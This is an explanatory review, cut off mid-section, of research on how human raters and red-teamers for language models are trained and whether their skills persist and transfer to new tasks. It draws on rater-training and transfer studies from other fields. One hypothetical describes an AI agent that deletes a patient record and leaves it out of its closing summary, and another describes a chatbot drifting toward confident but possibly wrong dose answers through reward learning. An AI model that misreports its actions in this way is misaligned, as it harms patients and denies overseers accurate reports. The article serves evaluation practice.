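# Do trained human raters and red-teamers retain and transfer their skills?

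## What raters and red-teamers are trained to do

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn language mostly from text that people wrote for other purposes. To shape how a model behaves, developers pay some people to compare or score its answers, and pay or invite others to try to make it misbehave. Many of these people first get some training, which may be a page of rules or several rounds of practice with feedback. Developers then rely on them to handle material the training didn't cover, sometimes for months.

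Psychologists have argued for a century over how far a trained skill carries over to new cases, and have measured how fast skills fade. Few researchers have studied either in people who do AI work, so much of the useful evidence comes from other jobs, such as rating employees' performance or searching X-ray images of baggage for weapons.

### The three roles

A rater judges a model's outputs. Raters who supply feedback for training a model are annotators, and raters who assess a system are evaluators, though researchers often call both groups annotators. A red-teamer tries to make an AI system fail so that the developer can find and fix the failure.

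An annotator's judgements usually reach the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the simplest version in four steps. First, people rank alternative outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, where several people ranked the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. Third, the developer uses the results to build a reward model, a second model that can score any output against the criterion, including outputs no person has read. Finally, further training makes the language model more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) also lists yes/no verdicts and free-text comments on how the model could improve as forms of feedback.

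Suppose a rater trained on a chatbot's answers to medical questions tends, without noticing, to favour whichever of two answers sounds more certain. The reward model can learn that preference, and the chatbot will then drift towards confident answers about drug doses, whether or not they are right. Combining several people's rankings may cancel out one rater's habit, but it will not remove a habit that all the raters learned from the same training. An evaluator with the same habit may score a system too highly in a safety assessment, and the developer may then release it before it is ready.

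Language models now do some of this rating, but people may still set the standard. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) studied how safely models respond to users with delusions. Its instructions for the model that scored the replies included three reference conversations that trained raters had annotated.

The US military coined the term "red-teaming" for exercises in which some of its own forces played the enemy, and computer security specialists later adopted it (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*). With generative AI, it often means provoking a model into hateful, dangerous or false output before a user does, because any failure that testers don't provoke stays in the system.

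Red-teamers' backgrounds vary widely. OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, most of them from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the departments that police harmful content. Early in developing its models, Anthropic enlisted several hundred untrained crowdworkers and told them to "make the AI behave badly". Over 2,000 volunteers, some of them children, attacked the largest models at the DEFCON hacking conference in 2023. Company employees who red-team usually understand how models work, but Gillespie and colleagues observe that they may have little training in other areas the job requires, such as law, ethics or the cultures in which people will use the product. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes crowdworkers as starting with less expertise but able to build up knowledge of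 a domain as they work.

### What the training consists of

Projects that describe their raters' training in detail tend to use the same few components. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI tutors, describes most of them. Raters first read a document that defined 11 categories of risk and 48 sub-risks, with examples of safe and unsafe replies. For each category, they then studied three worked examples (one clearly safe, one clearly unsafe, one borderline), each with its correct label and the reason for it. Next they labelled 30 practice items on their own, or 15 in the stage that used crowdworkers, and discussed their disagreements as a group. Only raters who matched the reference labels on at least 80% of the practice items went on to the real task. Since there were fewer practice items than sub-risks, the practice set probably left some sub-risks out.

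Other projects train raters differently. *MENLO* (2025), which studies how native-like AI-written text sounds in 47 languages, used live training sessions, recordings for later review, and practice tests on qualities such as tone and fluency. The pass mark was again 80%, and raters who fell short were retrained. The practice tests used English examples, so passing showed that a rater understood the categories in English, and the project relied on raters to apply them in other languages. *PLLuM* (2025), which covers a family of Polish language models, gave raters individual reports on their errors as well as group debriefings. *Lost in Delusion* showed raters the correct answer and a written justification after each practice case.

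Some teams keep checking raters' work after annotation begins. In *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), the researchers held two check-ins in the first week and one a week after that. Between meetings, they reviewed the ratings for missing explanations and signs of misunderstanding, and sent faulty work back. Halfway through, they measured agreement between raters. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) adds random spot checks and "gold" tasks, which are items with an answer key. The guide considers gold tasks ideal for objective work with strictly defined rules, but warns that they take a long time to prepare because the set has to be large and varied enough to represent the real data.

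Much of this preparation is selection rather than teaching. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) distinguishes annotator training from qualification filters, which admit people by traits such as native language or past record, and qualification tests, which people must pass before starting. If a project trains 100 people and keeps the 60 who pass, their good work may be due more to abilities they already had than to the training. A passing score also measures performance only on the day of the test, on items similar to those in the training.

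Red-teamers also get instructions, though these are not practice with feedback. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 works on AI red-teaming, of which 38 involved human red-teamers and the rest automated methods. Instructions for people typically open by stating the objective. They may suggest topics and lines of attack, and they often include rules about what not to do. Otherwise they vary, and some don't define what counts as harmful while others list categories of harm with criteria for each. Across all the works, engagements lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks, and the expertise organisers asked for ranged from none to a professional licence. How much coaching red-teamers get is hard to tell from such reports because, as Feffer and colleagues point out, in-person exercises may have included clarifying conversations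 that nobody wrote up.

### How often papers mention training

Few projects report as much detail as those above. In *Who Annotates in NLP*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how often researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that language models come from, report such details. They searched the field's main conference and journal papers from 2018 to 2025 for 34 keywords related to human annotation and found 1,603 usable papers. Because one paper may use different raters for different tasks, they counted tasks rather than papers and found 2,667. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract the details of each task.

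The team checked the extraction by having people code 41 other papers by hand and resolve their disagreements. The model's agreement with the resolved answers had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two people coding independently had an alpha of 0.59. This level of agreement is high enough to identify broad patterns but too low to judge individual papers.

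| Detail of the annotation task | Share of tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| How the team recruited raters | 90.4% |
| Raters' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items rated | 86.0% |
| Released guidelines | 34.1% |
| Raters' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training of raters | 18.7% |

Papers reported anything about training for fewer than one task in five. They documented tasks in which people evaluated a model's output less well than tasks in which people built a dataset, and training was among the details that evaluation studies more often left out. Kunilovskaya and colleagues note that a missing report does not prove that no training took place. They also think their percentages may be too high, because a keyword search favours papers that emphasise their human annotation.

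AI companies don't disclose much more about this training. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and found only limited detail on how their developers select and train annotators. So for most deployed systems, outsiders can't tell what raters learned or whether they retained it.

### What counts as skill

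Coyne compares two projects from 2022 that took opposite approaches to who should supply the right answers for a practice test.

The OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They favoured applicants who ranked outputs as they did, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement, and answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. Anthropic's researchers left "helpful" and "harmless" undefined and "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". They picked people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. They did not filter by agreement, though they banned a small number of people whose work was very poor.

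Coyne separates three jobs that a rater might be doing in such projects. The first is extending the designers' judgement to cases they have no time for. Skill then means predicting what the designers would say, and their label is correct by definition. The second is supplying evidence. If a medical rater is there to say whether a dose is dangerous, skill means being right about the dose, and the rater can be right where the researchers' label is wrong. If the evidence concerns what the public finds offensive, an unusual answer is not a mistake, and it matters mainly that the raters as a group resemble the public. The third is exercising authority. The raters, as a representative sample of the population, decide what the system should do, and there is no outside standard for judging their decision correct or incorrect.

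Requiring raters to match at least 80% of expert labels makes sense if their job is to apply the designers' judgement, or to report facts that the experts have right. It does harm if raters are meant to represent the public, because it removes the people whose dissent the project was supposed to record. The rater's role also affects how to interpret changes over time. If a rater agreed with the researchers on 85% of items in January and 70% in July, the drop would be a loss of skill under OpenAI's design. Where a developer has asked raters to interpret "harmless" for themselves, the same drop might be a change of mind, which the developer has no obvious reason to correct.

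Neither project kept strictly to one view. Anthropic ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which let the researchers' opinions influence the ratings. OpenAI told its raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standards. Coyne suspects that such vagueness partly explains why raters so often disagree. This is plausible, though the argument is based on the projects' documents rather than on observing raters at work.

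Measuring a red-teamer's success requires someone to decide what counts as harmful, though the measure seems plainer than a rater's because the model either produces something harmful or does not. In Anthropic's early exercise, the crowdworkers attacked the model and then judged its replies, so they needed a rater's skill as well as an attacker's.

### Transfer: new cases and later dates

Where a standard does exist, we can ask whether people still meet it outside the training room. Researchers call this transfer of training, and the usual definition comes from a 1988 review by the management scholars Timothy Baldwin and J. Kevin Ford: how far trainees effectively apply on the job what they gained in training. *Assessing the effectiveness of a sexual and reproductive health and rights training*, a study of health workers that uses their model, restates its two conditions. Trainees must apply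 what they learned to their own work (generalisation) and keep doing so over time (maintenance). A rater can fail either one alone. For example, a rater who rates new material well for a fortnight and then slides back into old habits has failed on maintenance. A rater could also fail on generalisation alone, and still score the practice items perfectly a year later but rate other material poorly.

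*Training Transfer*, a 2022 summary from the Quality Improvement Center for Workforce Development (QIC-WD), distinguishes maximum transfer from typical transfer. Maximum transfer is what people can do when prompted to try their hardest. Typical transfer is what they do over a long stretch of ordinary work, without prompting or a sense of being assessed. Raters know when they are taking a qualification test, so it measures something close to maximum transfer, but the reward model is trained on the ratings they produce in ordinary work.

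Transfer is near when the new task closely resembles the training and far when it differs a lot. This scale builds on Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth's 1901 proposal that a skill carries over to the extent that two tasks share identical elements. According to a National Academies chapter, it follows that training that exactly simulated the job should transfer perfectly, but this situation rarely exists. Distance also can't be reduced to a single quantity. *When and where do we apply what we learn* (2002) sorts studies along nine dimensions and argues that a single figure for the size of far transfer would be misguided.

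Suppose a medical rater was trained on a chatbot's answers to questions about common drugs. Rating answers about a drug that never came up in training is near transfer, because the format, the scale and the kinds of error stay the same. Six months later, the developer moves the rater to transcripts of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself with software tools. In one 60-step transcript, the agent rearranges a clinic's appointments and updates patients' records. The rater now has to follow a chain of actions instead of reading one answer, and the worst error may be a deleted record that the agent's closing message doesn't mention. The new task differs modestly from the training in subject matter but greatly in format and type of error, and the rater has also had six months to forget the training.

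Skills can be closed, meaning that people should perform them the same way each time, or open, meaning that people have freedom in how they apply a principle. The medical rater uses closed skills to fill in the form and apply rules such as "mark down any answer that gives a dose without a unit". Deciding whether an omission could hurt a patient is an open skill, and it has some chance of being useful on agent transcripts, where the rule about units will seldom apply. Red-teaming relies more on open skills. Typing in an attack from a list is a closed skill that stops being useful once the developer has blocked that attack, while working out why the attack succeeded, and what else might succeed for the same reason, is an open skill.

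Whether a skill is open or closed affects what a developer can do about transfer. In *The State of Transfer of Training Research* (2017), Baldwin, Ford and Blume note that, according to a 2010 meta-analysis, most factors that predict transfer do so more strongly for open skills than for closed ones. They also remark, from their experience of running courses and not from data, that trainees expect to transfer much more than they do. If that holds for raters, the medical rater's confidence about the agent transcripts is a poor guide to how well they will rate them. A low score on those transcripts would also be hard to interpret, because the rater may have forgotten the training or may never have been able to apply it to agent transcripts, and a developer who tests only the new transcripts cannot tell which.

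## How training gives raters a shared standard

Frame-of-reference training is the rater-training method with the most research behind it. Bernardin and Buckley proposed it in 1981 for people who judge employees' performance. It is meant to give all raters the same idea of what good and bad work look like. The *SafeTutors* project trained its raters in much the same way.

### The steps

Gorman (2008), in *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness via Performance Schema Accuracy*, used a standard version of the training that took about 45 minutes. The trainees were undergraduates who would later watch videos of managers, each meeting with a subordinate, and rate the managers on five dimensions: analysis, decisiveness, leadership, confrontation and sensitivity.

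1. The trainer read out a definition of each dimension and the labels on the scale, which ran from 1 (extremely weak) to 5 (exceptional).
2. The trainer described behaviour at different levels, such as what a manager who deserves a 2 for leadership does and what one who deserves a 4 does. Trainees also practised matching sample behaviours to dimensions.
3. Trainees watched and rated a practice video of a manager who did some things well and others badly.
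4. The trainer wrote everyone's ratings on a board, and the group discussed them.
5. The trainer gave the reference rating for each dimension, which experts had set, and explained why the manager deserved it.

Many courses then repeat steps 3 to 5 with further cases.

AI projects can go wrong at the first step, writing the guidelines. *Thomson* (2026), which describes how its developers work with expert annotators, cites an analysis of guidelines for human evaluation in which 77% had at least one flaw, such as an ambiguous definition or an ignored edge case. Even good definitions may not be enough without examples. In *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, handlers of search dogs rated the dogs' work against a written list of benchmarks, and at least some of them needed more than the list. The choice of practice cases also matters. The *Thomson* team fills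 its practice batch with edge cases because annotators are likely to disagree on them.

### Why warnings about errors were not enough

Earlier courses taught raters to avoid common errors such as leniency (rating everyone too high), central tendency (staying near the middle of the scale), and halo (letting one overall impression influence the rating on every dimension). Trainees learned these definitions, often with graphs showing how each error affects a set of ratings.

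Rater error training reduced leniency and halo, but Bernardin and Pence found in 1980 that it also made ratings less accurate. Some employees are good at everything, and a rater who has learned to distrust a row of high scores will mark them down on something. *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamovlis, 1990) calls this a biased response set, meaning a habit of giving a certain pattern of ratings regardless of performance. Someone who rates chatbot answers could pick up the same habit from a warning against giving too many fives, and would then penalise a model for good answers. Frame-of-reference training teaches raters what deserves a five without telling them how many to give.

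Warnings about rating errors may do no harm as part of a larger course. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, compared several kinds of training in 85 students and 42 employees. People who studied rating errors knew more about them afterwards. The group that combined error training with frame-of-reference training and practice in observation came closest to the experts' ratings of an employee's core tasks. The student groups had only 15 to 19 members each, so this is weak evidence for any particular combination.

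### What "accurate" means

Researchers usually measure a rater's accuracy against reference ratings. A rater can match these closely in one respect and poorly in another, so in 1955 the psychologist Lee Cronbach split accuracy into components. The invented ratings below show three of them. Each rater scored three chatbot answers from 1 to 5, first for correctness and then for clarity.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Overall average |
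|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference rating | 4, 4 | 2, 4 | 3, 1 | 3 |
| Ada | 5, 5 | 3, 5 | 4, 2 | 4 |
| Ben | 2, 2 | 2, 4 | 5, 3 | 3 |
| Cleo | 4, 4 | 4, 2 | 1, 3 | 3 |

Ada is wrong only about the overall level, a component Cronbach called elevation. Every score is one point too high, so the differences between answers are right. Ben has the right overall average but puts the answers in the wrong order (differential elevation). The reference averages are 4, 3 and 2, and Ben's are 2, 3 and 4. Cleo gets each answer's average right but mixes up its strengths and weaknesses (differential accuracy). Answer 2 is clear but wrong, and Cleo rated it correct but unclear. A fourth component, stereotype accuracy, covers errors about a whole dimension, such as marking every answer too low for clarity.

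Which error matters depends on how the developer uses the ratings. If the developer uses Ada's scores only to rank answers for a reward model, the extra point cancels out and the rankings are correct. If the developer releases any system that averages 3.5 or more, Ada will pass one that should fail. Ben would get that release decision right, but a reward model trained on his rankings would learn to score the worst answer highest.

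Many studies use another measure, from Walter Borman, that is also called differential accuracy. For each dimension, it correlates the rater's scores with the reference scores across cases, then averages the results. It ignores the overall level of the scores, so Ada's correlations are 1. Ben's and Cleo's are 0 on both dimensions.

### What changes in the rater

The usual explanation of why the training works is that it changes raters' schemas, the structures of knowledge that people build from experience and use to organise new information. An untrained rater has a schema of a good manager that may count bluntness as leadership. The training is supposed to replace this schema with the one taught, so that the rater sorts each behaviour under the right dimension and level while watching.

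Earlier researchers had mostly inferred this change from what raters could remember afterwards. Gorman and Rentsch (2009), in *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy*, measured raters' schemas directly. Gorman's dissertation reports the experiment in full. They randomly assigned 73 students to frame-of-reference training and 71 to a control session of the same length, in which students heard the definitions and watched a general video about performance appraisal. Before and after the session, each student judged the similarity of all 105 pairs of 15 managerial behaviours. Three experts judged the same pairs. The researchers then used multidimensional scaling to score each student from 0 to 1 on how well their judgements fitted the experts'.

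Trained students' average score rose from 0.87 to 0.90, while the control group stayed at 0.87. The rise was large compared with the spread between students (d = 0.90). The trained students also rated the videos more accurately on all five measures. Training accounted for 32% of the variation in accuracy on the measure of overall level, 29% on Borman's measure, and 11% to 17% on the other three.

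The link between the two results is weaker. Across all 144 students, those with more expert-like schemas rated more accurately, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.31. But training improved both schemas and accuracy, so the two would correlate to some extent even if schemas had no effect on ratings. Within the trained group, the correlation was statistically significant only for overall level (0.21) and Borman's measure (0.25), and within the control group it was never significant. After Gorman controlled for students' scores on a test of matching behaviours to dimensions, schemas explained a further 3% of the variation in accuracy of level and 5% on Borman's measure. Schema change may therefore explain part of the gain in accuracy, but most of the gain either has another source or reflects changes the study didn't capture. A decade later, Baret (2018), in *How Does Frame-of-Reference Training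 Increase Rater Accuracy?*, still described the mechanism as poorly understood.

### How large the effect is

In 1994, Woehr and Huffcutt pooled the existing experiments and found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy by an average of d = 0.83 compared with control groups or no training. If accuracy scores follow a normal distribution, the average trained rater was more accurate than about 80% of untrained ones. In *Rater training revisited* (2012), Roch, Woehr and colleagues pooled over four times as many studies and estimated an effect of d = 0.50, which puts the average trained rater ahead of about 69% of untrained ones.

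According to Rosales Sánchez and colleagues, Roch's team attributed the difference to sample size, the number of effects in each analysis and the measures of accuracy. An average of a few small experiments can easily be too high. The average also depends on how many studies used each measure, because the training doesn't improve every kind of accuracy equally. Roch and colleagues found some of the largest gains on Borman's measure. The 0.50 estimate is better because it is based on far more evidence, and none of these explanations implies that the training got worse.

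Even the figure of 0.50 may include gains that come from practice alone. Gorman's control students, for instance, did not rate a practice video. McCusker and Hauenstein's 2017 experiment, *Rater training*, used a more demanding control group, which let them separate the effects of the course's parts. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. The teaching content increased agreement among raters but brought their ratings no closer to the reference ratings than the control group's.

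Many AI projects judge rater training by how much the raters agree. If McCusker and Hauenstein's result holds for AI work, a talk about the guidelines could raise agreement without changing accuracy. A developer with an extra hour for training would do better to use it for more practice cases with feedback.

### Where trained and untrained raters differ

Gorman, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond rating accuracy*, studied the effects of the training without measuring accuracy. They combined four experiments in which 471 students at three universities had rated the same two videos, one of a weak manager and one of a strong manager, and estimated how much of the variation in the ratings came from each source.

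| Source of variation | Trained raters | Untrained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the weak and the strong manager | 54.6% | 33.5% |
| Raters disagreeing about how far apart the two managers were | 13.0% | 22.8% |
| Which university ran the session | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Remaining variation, including random error | 25.9% | 39.3% |

After training, the ratings depended more on the manager and less on who was rating. Almost all of the improvement was in ratings of the weak manager. Trained and untrained raters scored the strong manager about the same, but untrained raters scored the weak one too high on five of the six scales. This is encouraging for safety work, where a rater's main job is to notice bad output. However, there was only one weak manager, whom experts had rated at 2.7 on most dimensions. The untrained groups also had no practice video, so practice may again explain part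 of the difference.

Most participants in these four experiments had no experience of rating performance. Training has had weaker results with professionals who have their own standards. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people who examine medical, nursing and other health students. Training that aimed to align examiners' standards mostly used frame-of-reference methods and had inconsistent effects, sometimes only making examiners stricter. In a randomised trial with 171 examiners from 12 medical schools, those who rated and discussed two benchmark videos were no more accurate overall than those who did not, but they were more accurate on borderline performances, and the most unusual examiners moved closer to the rest. *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity* (Maniar)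 reports a trial in which 47 surgeons were randomly assigned to frame-of-reference training or none before they assessed trainees' suturing. The training had no significant effect.

One reason may be that it is easier to give people a new schema than to replace one they already have. In Gorman's experiment, 77% of students had never rated anyone's job performance. Thampy and colleagues also review interviews with 16 medical examiners, some of whom adjusted their standards to the benchmark while others dismissed it, particularly if they found the justification unconvincing. If the same is true of AI work, a short course will change a newly hired crowdworker's ratings more than those of a doctor hired to rate medical answers.

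Evidence from AI projects is more limited. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026), three experts wrote a scale for judging chatbots' replies to people seeking mental-health support. Seven graduate students in clinical fields rated a practice set, attended a workshop on their disagreements and then rated again. Six moved closer to the experts' ratings, by 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The seventh moved further away, and the team dropped that person from the project. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the gains could be due to practice.

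Long training doesn't guarantee agreement either. The annotators in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) trained for a semester, with homework and group discussion, to label evaluative language in texts. They still agreed too little for their labels to be reliable training data. They were all non-native speakers of English, which may have made the task harder.

### When the experts set the standard

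Almost every accuracy figure above measures agreement with experts. In Gorman's experiment, the experts were three graduate students who rated the videos separately and then settled their differences by discussion. The trainer taught their standard, and the researchers scored trainees against it. If the three had shared a mistaken idea of leadership, trainees who picked it up would have scored as more accurate.

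Defenders of the method can point out that experts who rate independently and then compare notes should make fewer mistakes than a beginner. They can also cite evidence that doesn't depend on the experts' ratings. In a 2002 study of 122 assessors, Schleicher and colleagues found that frame-of-reference training improved criterion-related validity, which is how well ratings correspond to a separate measure they ought to predict. Copying the experts' quirks would not improve it. A developer can often make a similar check on factual questions about AI output. For example, if experts teach raters which drug doses are dangerous, the developer can compare both groups' judgments with the medical literature.

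No such check exists when raters disagree about values. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has decided to stop speaking to her parents. One answer supports her decision and another urges her to reconsider. Two raters may understand both answers and still prefer different ones, because one cares more about her independence and the other about family ties. A trainer who explains why the supportive answer deserves a 4 can probably get them to agree, and their measured accuracy will rise. But they will have learned the developer's preference, which defeats the purpose if they are there to represent the public.

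Experts have trouble with such judgements too. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated AI-written emotional support on three qualities, Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. They agreed least on Endorse, with a weighted kappa of 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement. That estimate is rough (the interval runs from 0.04 to 0.64), and the disagreement may have come from an unclear definition as much as from values. The researchers averaged the two experts' scores to make a reference. Averaging reduces random error, but if the experts differ on principle, the average may be a view that neither of them holds.

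The usual ways of resolving disagreement have the same limitation. The *Thomson* team sends deadlocks between annotators to a neutral expert. The expert may know the answer to a question of fact, but on a question of values the expert is deciding for everyone, and the annotators may mistake that decision for a correction. Removing raters who disagree with the others is riskier. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) allowed this in a study whose annotators had degrees in the subjects of the documents they graded. The team excluded one person, and restoring that person's reviews changed the main result only from 72.4% to 72.3%. The same rule could have a much larger effect in a task about values. Even among professionals, an unusual standard may be worth keeping. *Guidelines*, on how doctors assess trainees with patients, gives the example of an assessor who heavily emphasises patient-centred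 interviewing because of real expertise in it.

A developer can avoid some of this by asking raters to describe and judge the answer in separate items on the form. Frame-of-reference training can reasonably teach raters to agree on whether an answer endorses the user's plan, since that is mostly a matter of description. A separate item can cover whether the answer *should* have endorsed the plan. If the developer wants to know what people think about that, the trainer should not supply a reference rating for it.

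## When trained judgement carries over to new cases

Gorman's students practised on a video of one manager and then rated videos of other managers on the same five dimensions, which is near transfer. The medical rater who moves from a chatbot's answers about drugs to the transcripts of an AI agent faces a much bigger change of task, and whether the training still helps depends partly on what the rater learned from it.

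### What carries over

Thorndike and Woodworth based their theory of identical elements on experiments in which people practised one judgement and then tried another. In one, people who had practised estimating the areas of rectangles improved much less on other shapes. The theory does not specify what counts as an element. For some tasks, later researchers defined elements as small mental steps, such as finding a word and moving the cursor to it. They could then predict how much knowing one text editor would help people learn another.

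Charles Judd argued in 1908 that people can also carry over a principle to new cases. He taught some schoolboys how water bends light, then had them and a group of untaught boys throw darts at an underwater target. Both groups did about equally well at the depth where they practised. When Judd made the water shallower, the boys who had learned the principle adjusted better. He published hardly any figures, so the experiment is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

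People may also judge a new case by its resemblance to cases they remember. Hättenschwiler, Merks and colleagues (2019), in *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*, write that an airport screener compares an object in the X-ray image with images stored in memory, and needs to make out fewer of its features if the object is familiar.

Suppose the medical rater learned in training to mark down an answer that left out a warning about mixing two drugs. Months later, an agent deletes a patient's record and doesn't mention it in its closing message. A rater who remembers only the example will probably miss this, because a deleted record looks nothing like a missing drug warning. A rater who learned to look for omissions that could hurt the patient is more likely to catch it. Thorndike and Woodworth's view implies that the training helps to the extent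 that the two tasks share steps, such as comparing what the text reports with what a doctor needs to know. These explanations are compatible, since a rater may well use remembered cases for familiar errors and principles for unfamiliar ones.

### How far the new task is from the training

Barnett and Ceci, in *When and where do we apply what we learn*, describe distance with three dimensions for the content of what people learned and six for the context in which they use it. The medical rater's move looks like this:

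| Dimension | In training | With agent transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | Rules about doses, some judgement about harm | Mostly judgement about harm |
| Performance change | More accurate scores | More accurate scores, and finding the error at all |
| Memory demands | The form asks about each kind of error | The rater has to notice that an old lesson applies |
| Knowledge domain | Common drugs | Appointments and patient records |
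| Physical context | The rater's own desk | The same desk |
| Temporal context | The same day | Six months later |
| Functional context | Practice with an answer key | Paid work without one |
| Social context | A group with a trainer | Alone |
| Modality | Reading one answer | Following a log of 60 steps |

A developer can't do much about the six months, but can easily reduce some of the other differences between training and the new case. In training, the form included reminders of what to look for. If the new form has a question about whether the agent did anything it failed to report, the rater no longer has to remember to check. That would help with this one error, though not with errors the developer hasn't thought of.

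The dimensions have no common unit, so the number of changed rows won't predict the rater's score. Barnett and Ceci concluded that substantial evidence supports transfer under some conditions, and that researchers had never tested the critical conditions for many key questions.

### Who uses their training at work

Workplace researchers usually measure trainees and their surroundings and then see who applies the training, rather than varying the distance between training and task. Blume, Ford and colleagues (2010), in *Transfer of Training*, pooled 89 such studies. Trainees transferred more if they had higher cognitive ability, were more conscientious and motivated, and worked in a supportive environment. Grossman and Salas (2011), in *The transfer of training*, note that cognitive ability was the strongest predictor. An earlier meta-analysis had put its correlation with transfer at 0.43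 after correction for imperfect measurement, or about 18% of the variation. Baldwin and colleagues report that extra steps before or after a course had only small effects on transfer.

For a developer, this seems to favour selection over add-ons, but it also makes it harder to tell how much the course itself contributed.

Most of these predictors matter more for open skills than for closed ones, though this doesn't mean that open skills transfer better. A person who has learned the steps for saving a file has little choice about how to do it, so motivation and a helpful boss make less difference. Someone who has learned to lead a team has more choice, and may use the lesson every day or never. The medical rater's judgement about harm is also an open skill, so the rater's circumstances should matter more for it than for the rule about units.

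Some of these correlations are too high because of how researchers measured transfer. A questionnaire might ask raters whether their supervisor supports them and whether they use what they learned. Raters who are happy in the job will be more likely to say yes to both, so support and transfer will correlate even if support has no effect. Blume and colleagues found that relationships were consistently stronger when the same person gave both answers on the same occasion.

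Supervisors' opinions can be misleading too. Baldwin and colleagues mention a study by Ellington and colleagues in which a longer gap after training was associated with lower scores on a standardised skill test, but not with lower supervisor ratings of how widely people used the skill. Perhaps people kept using a skill that was getting worse, or the supervisors didn't notice the decline. A developer who asks team leads whether raters are still doing well could be falsely reassured in the same way.

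Grossman and Salas also cite a meta-analysis from 2003, which found that the effects of training shrank substantially between tests of learning and later behaviour at work. This finding is more modest but better supported than the 1982 estimate they repeat, that only 10% of spending on training transfers to the job. People in the training business often quote that figure, but its originator gave no data for it.

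### What people can do and what they will do

One reason for this shrinkage is that trainees don't always do what they can. Huang and colleagues (2015) combined results from 144 papers and sorted the measures of transfer into maximum transfer (what trainees can do when they try) and typical transfer (what they do day to day). Cognitive ability, knowledge and skill at the end of the course were the better predictors of maximum transfer. Typical transfer depended more on motivation, confidence, conscientiousness and support at work.

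The two kinds of transfer were only weakly correlated, though few studies had measured both and those were small, so the true correlation could be higher. The difference in predictors is consistent with the two having different causes, which matters for how a developer responds to poor work. The medical rater may be able to trace all 60 steps of a transcript in a test, but read only the closing message in everyday work if the developer pays by the item. A different pay scheme might fix that, but another training course would not.

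### Baggage screening

Airport screeners, like people who rate AI systems for safety, look for things that are rare, varied and liable to change, and that someone may be trying to hide. Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues (2021), in *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, observe that some screeners never see a real threat in their career, only fake ones inserted into the images. But screeners recognise shapes, while raters mostly read and reason, so we can infer little about raters from the sizes of the effects below. The pattern of what carries over is more likely to be similar.

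*Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening* (McCarley, Kramer and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment in which 16 young adults searched X-ray images of cluttered bags for knives. Each person did five sessions of 300 bags, 60 of which contained a knife, and got feedback after every bag. The knives came from one set of four in the first four sessions and from a different-looking set of four in the fifth. Half of the participants started with each set, so any change in performance can't be explained by one set being harder. An eye tracker recorded where people looked.

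| | First session | Fourth session | Fifth session (new knives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knives found | 71% | 80% | 76% |
| Safe bags stopped | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Knives the person looked at | 69% | 66% | 69% |
| Knives found, if the person looked at them | 77% | 89% | 85% |

When the knives changed, people kept five of the nine percentage points they had gained. Practice had made them better at recognising a knife when they looked at it, but no more likely to look at it. Part of this ability to recognise knives was specific to the four they had practised on.

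The conditions favoured transfer, because every target was a knife and the researchers warned people that new ones were coming. McCarley and colleagues say that unfamiliar threats could hurt performance more at a real checkpoint. The researchers also made all the images from 89 bags, so each person saw every bag about 17 times on average. Some of what carried over to the fifth session may have been familiarity with the bags, which screeners at a real checkpoint would not have.

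McCarley and colleagues recommend training screeners on targets as varied as possible, and Kramer told the Illinois News Bureau that broad training is increasingly important because terrorists are creative. The advice is sensible, but the experiment didn't test it, because all the participants had the same narrow training.

In *The relationship between stimulus-response mappings and the detection of novel stimuli*, Madhavan and Gonzalez (2009) compared two kinds of practice. Twenty-two students searched 450 bags in shifts of ten, memorising five threatening objects before each shift. For half of the students, an object that was a threat in one shift was never harmless in another. For the other half, objects switched roles between shifts, as nail scissors do when airport rules change. All 22 students, along with 11 who had no practice, then searched 150 bags for threats they had never seen.

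The measure was sensitivity (d′), which is how well a person tells dangerous bags from safe ones. It combines the share of threats found with the share of safe bags wrongly stopped, and someone guessing scores 0. This separates skill from threshold, which is how readily a person says "dangerous". For example, a screener who stops every bag finds every threat but has no sensitivity, because they also stop every safe bag.

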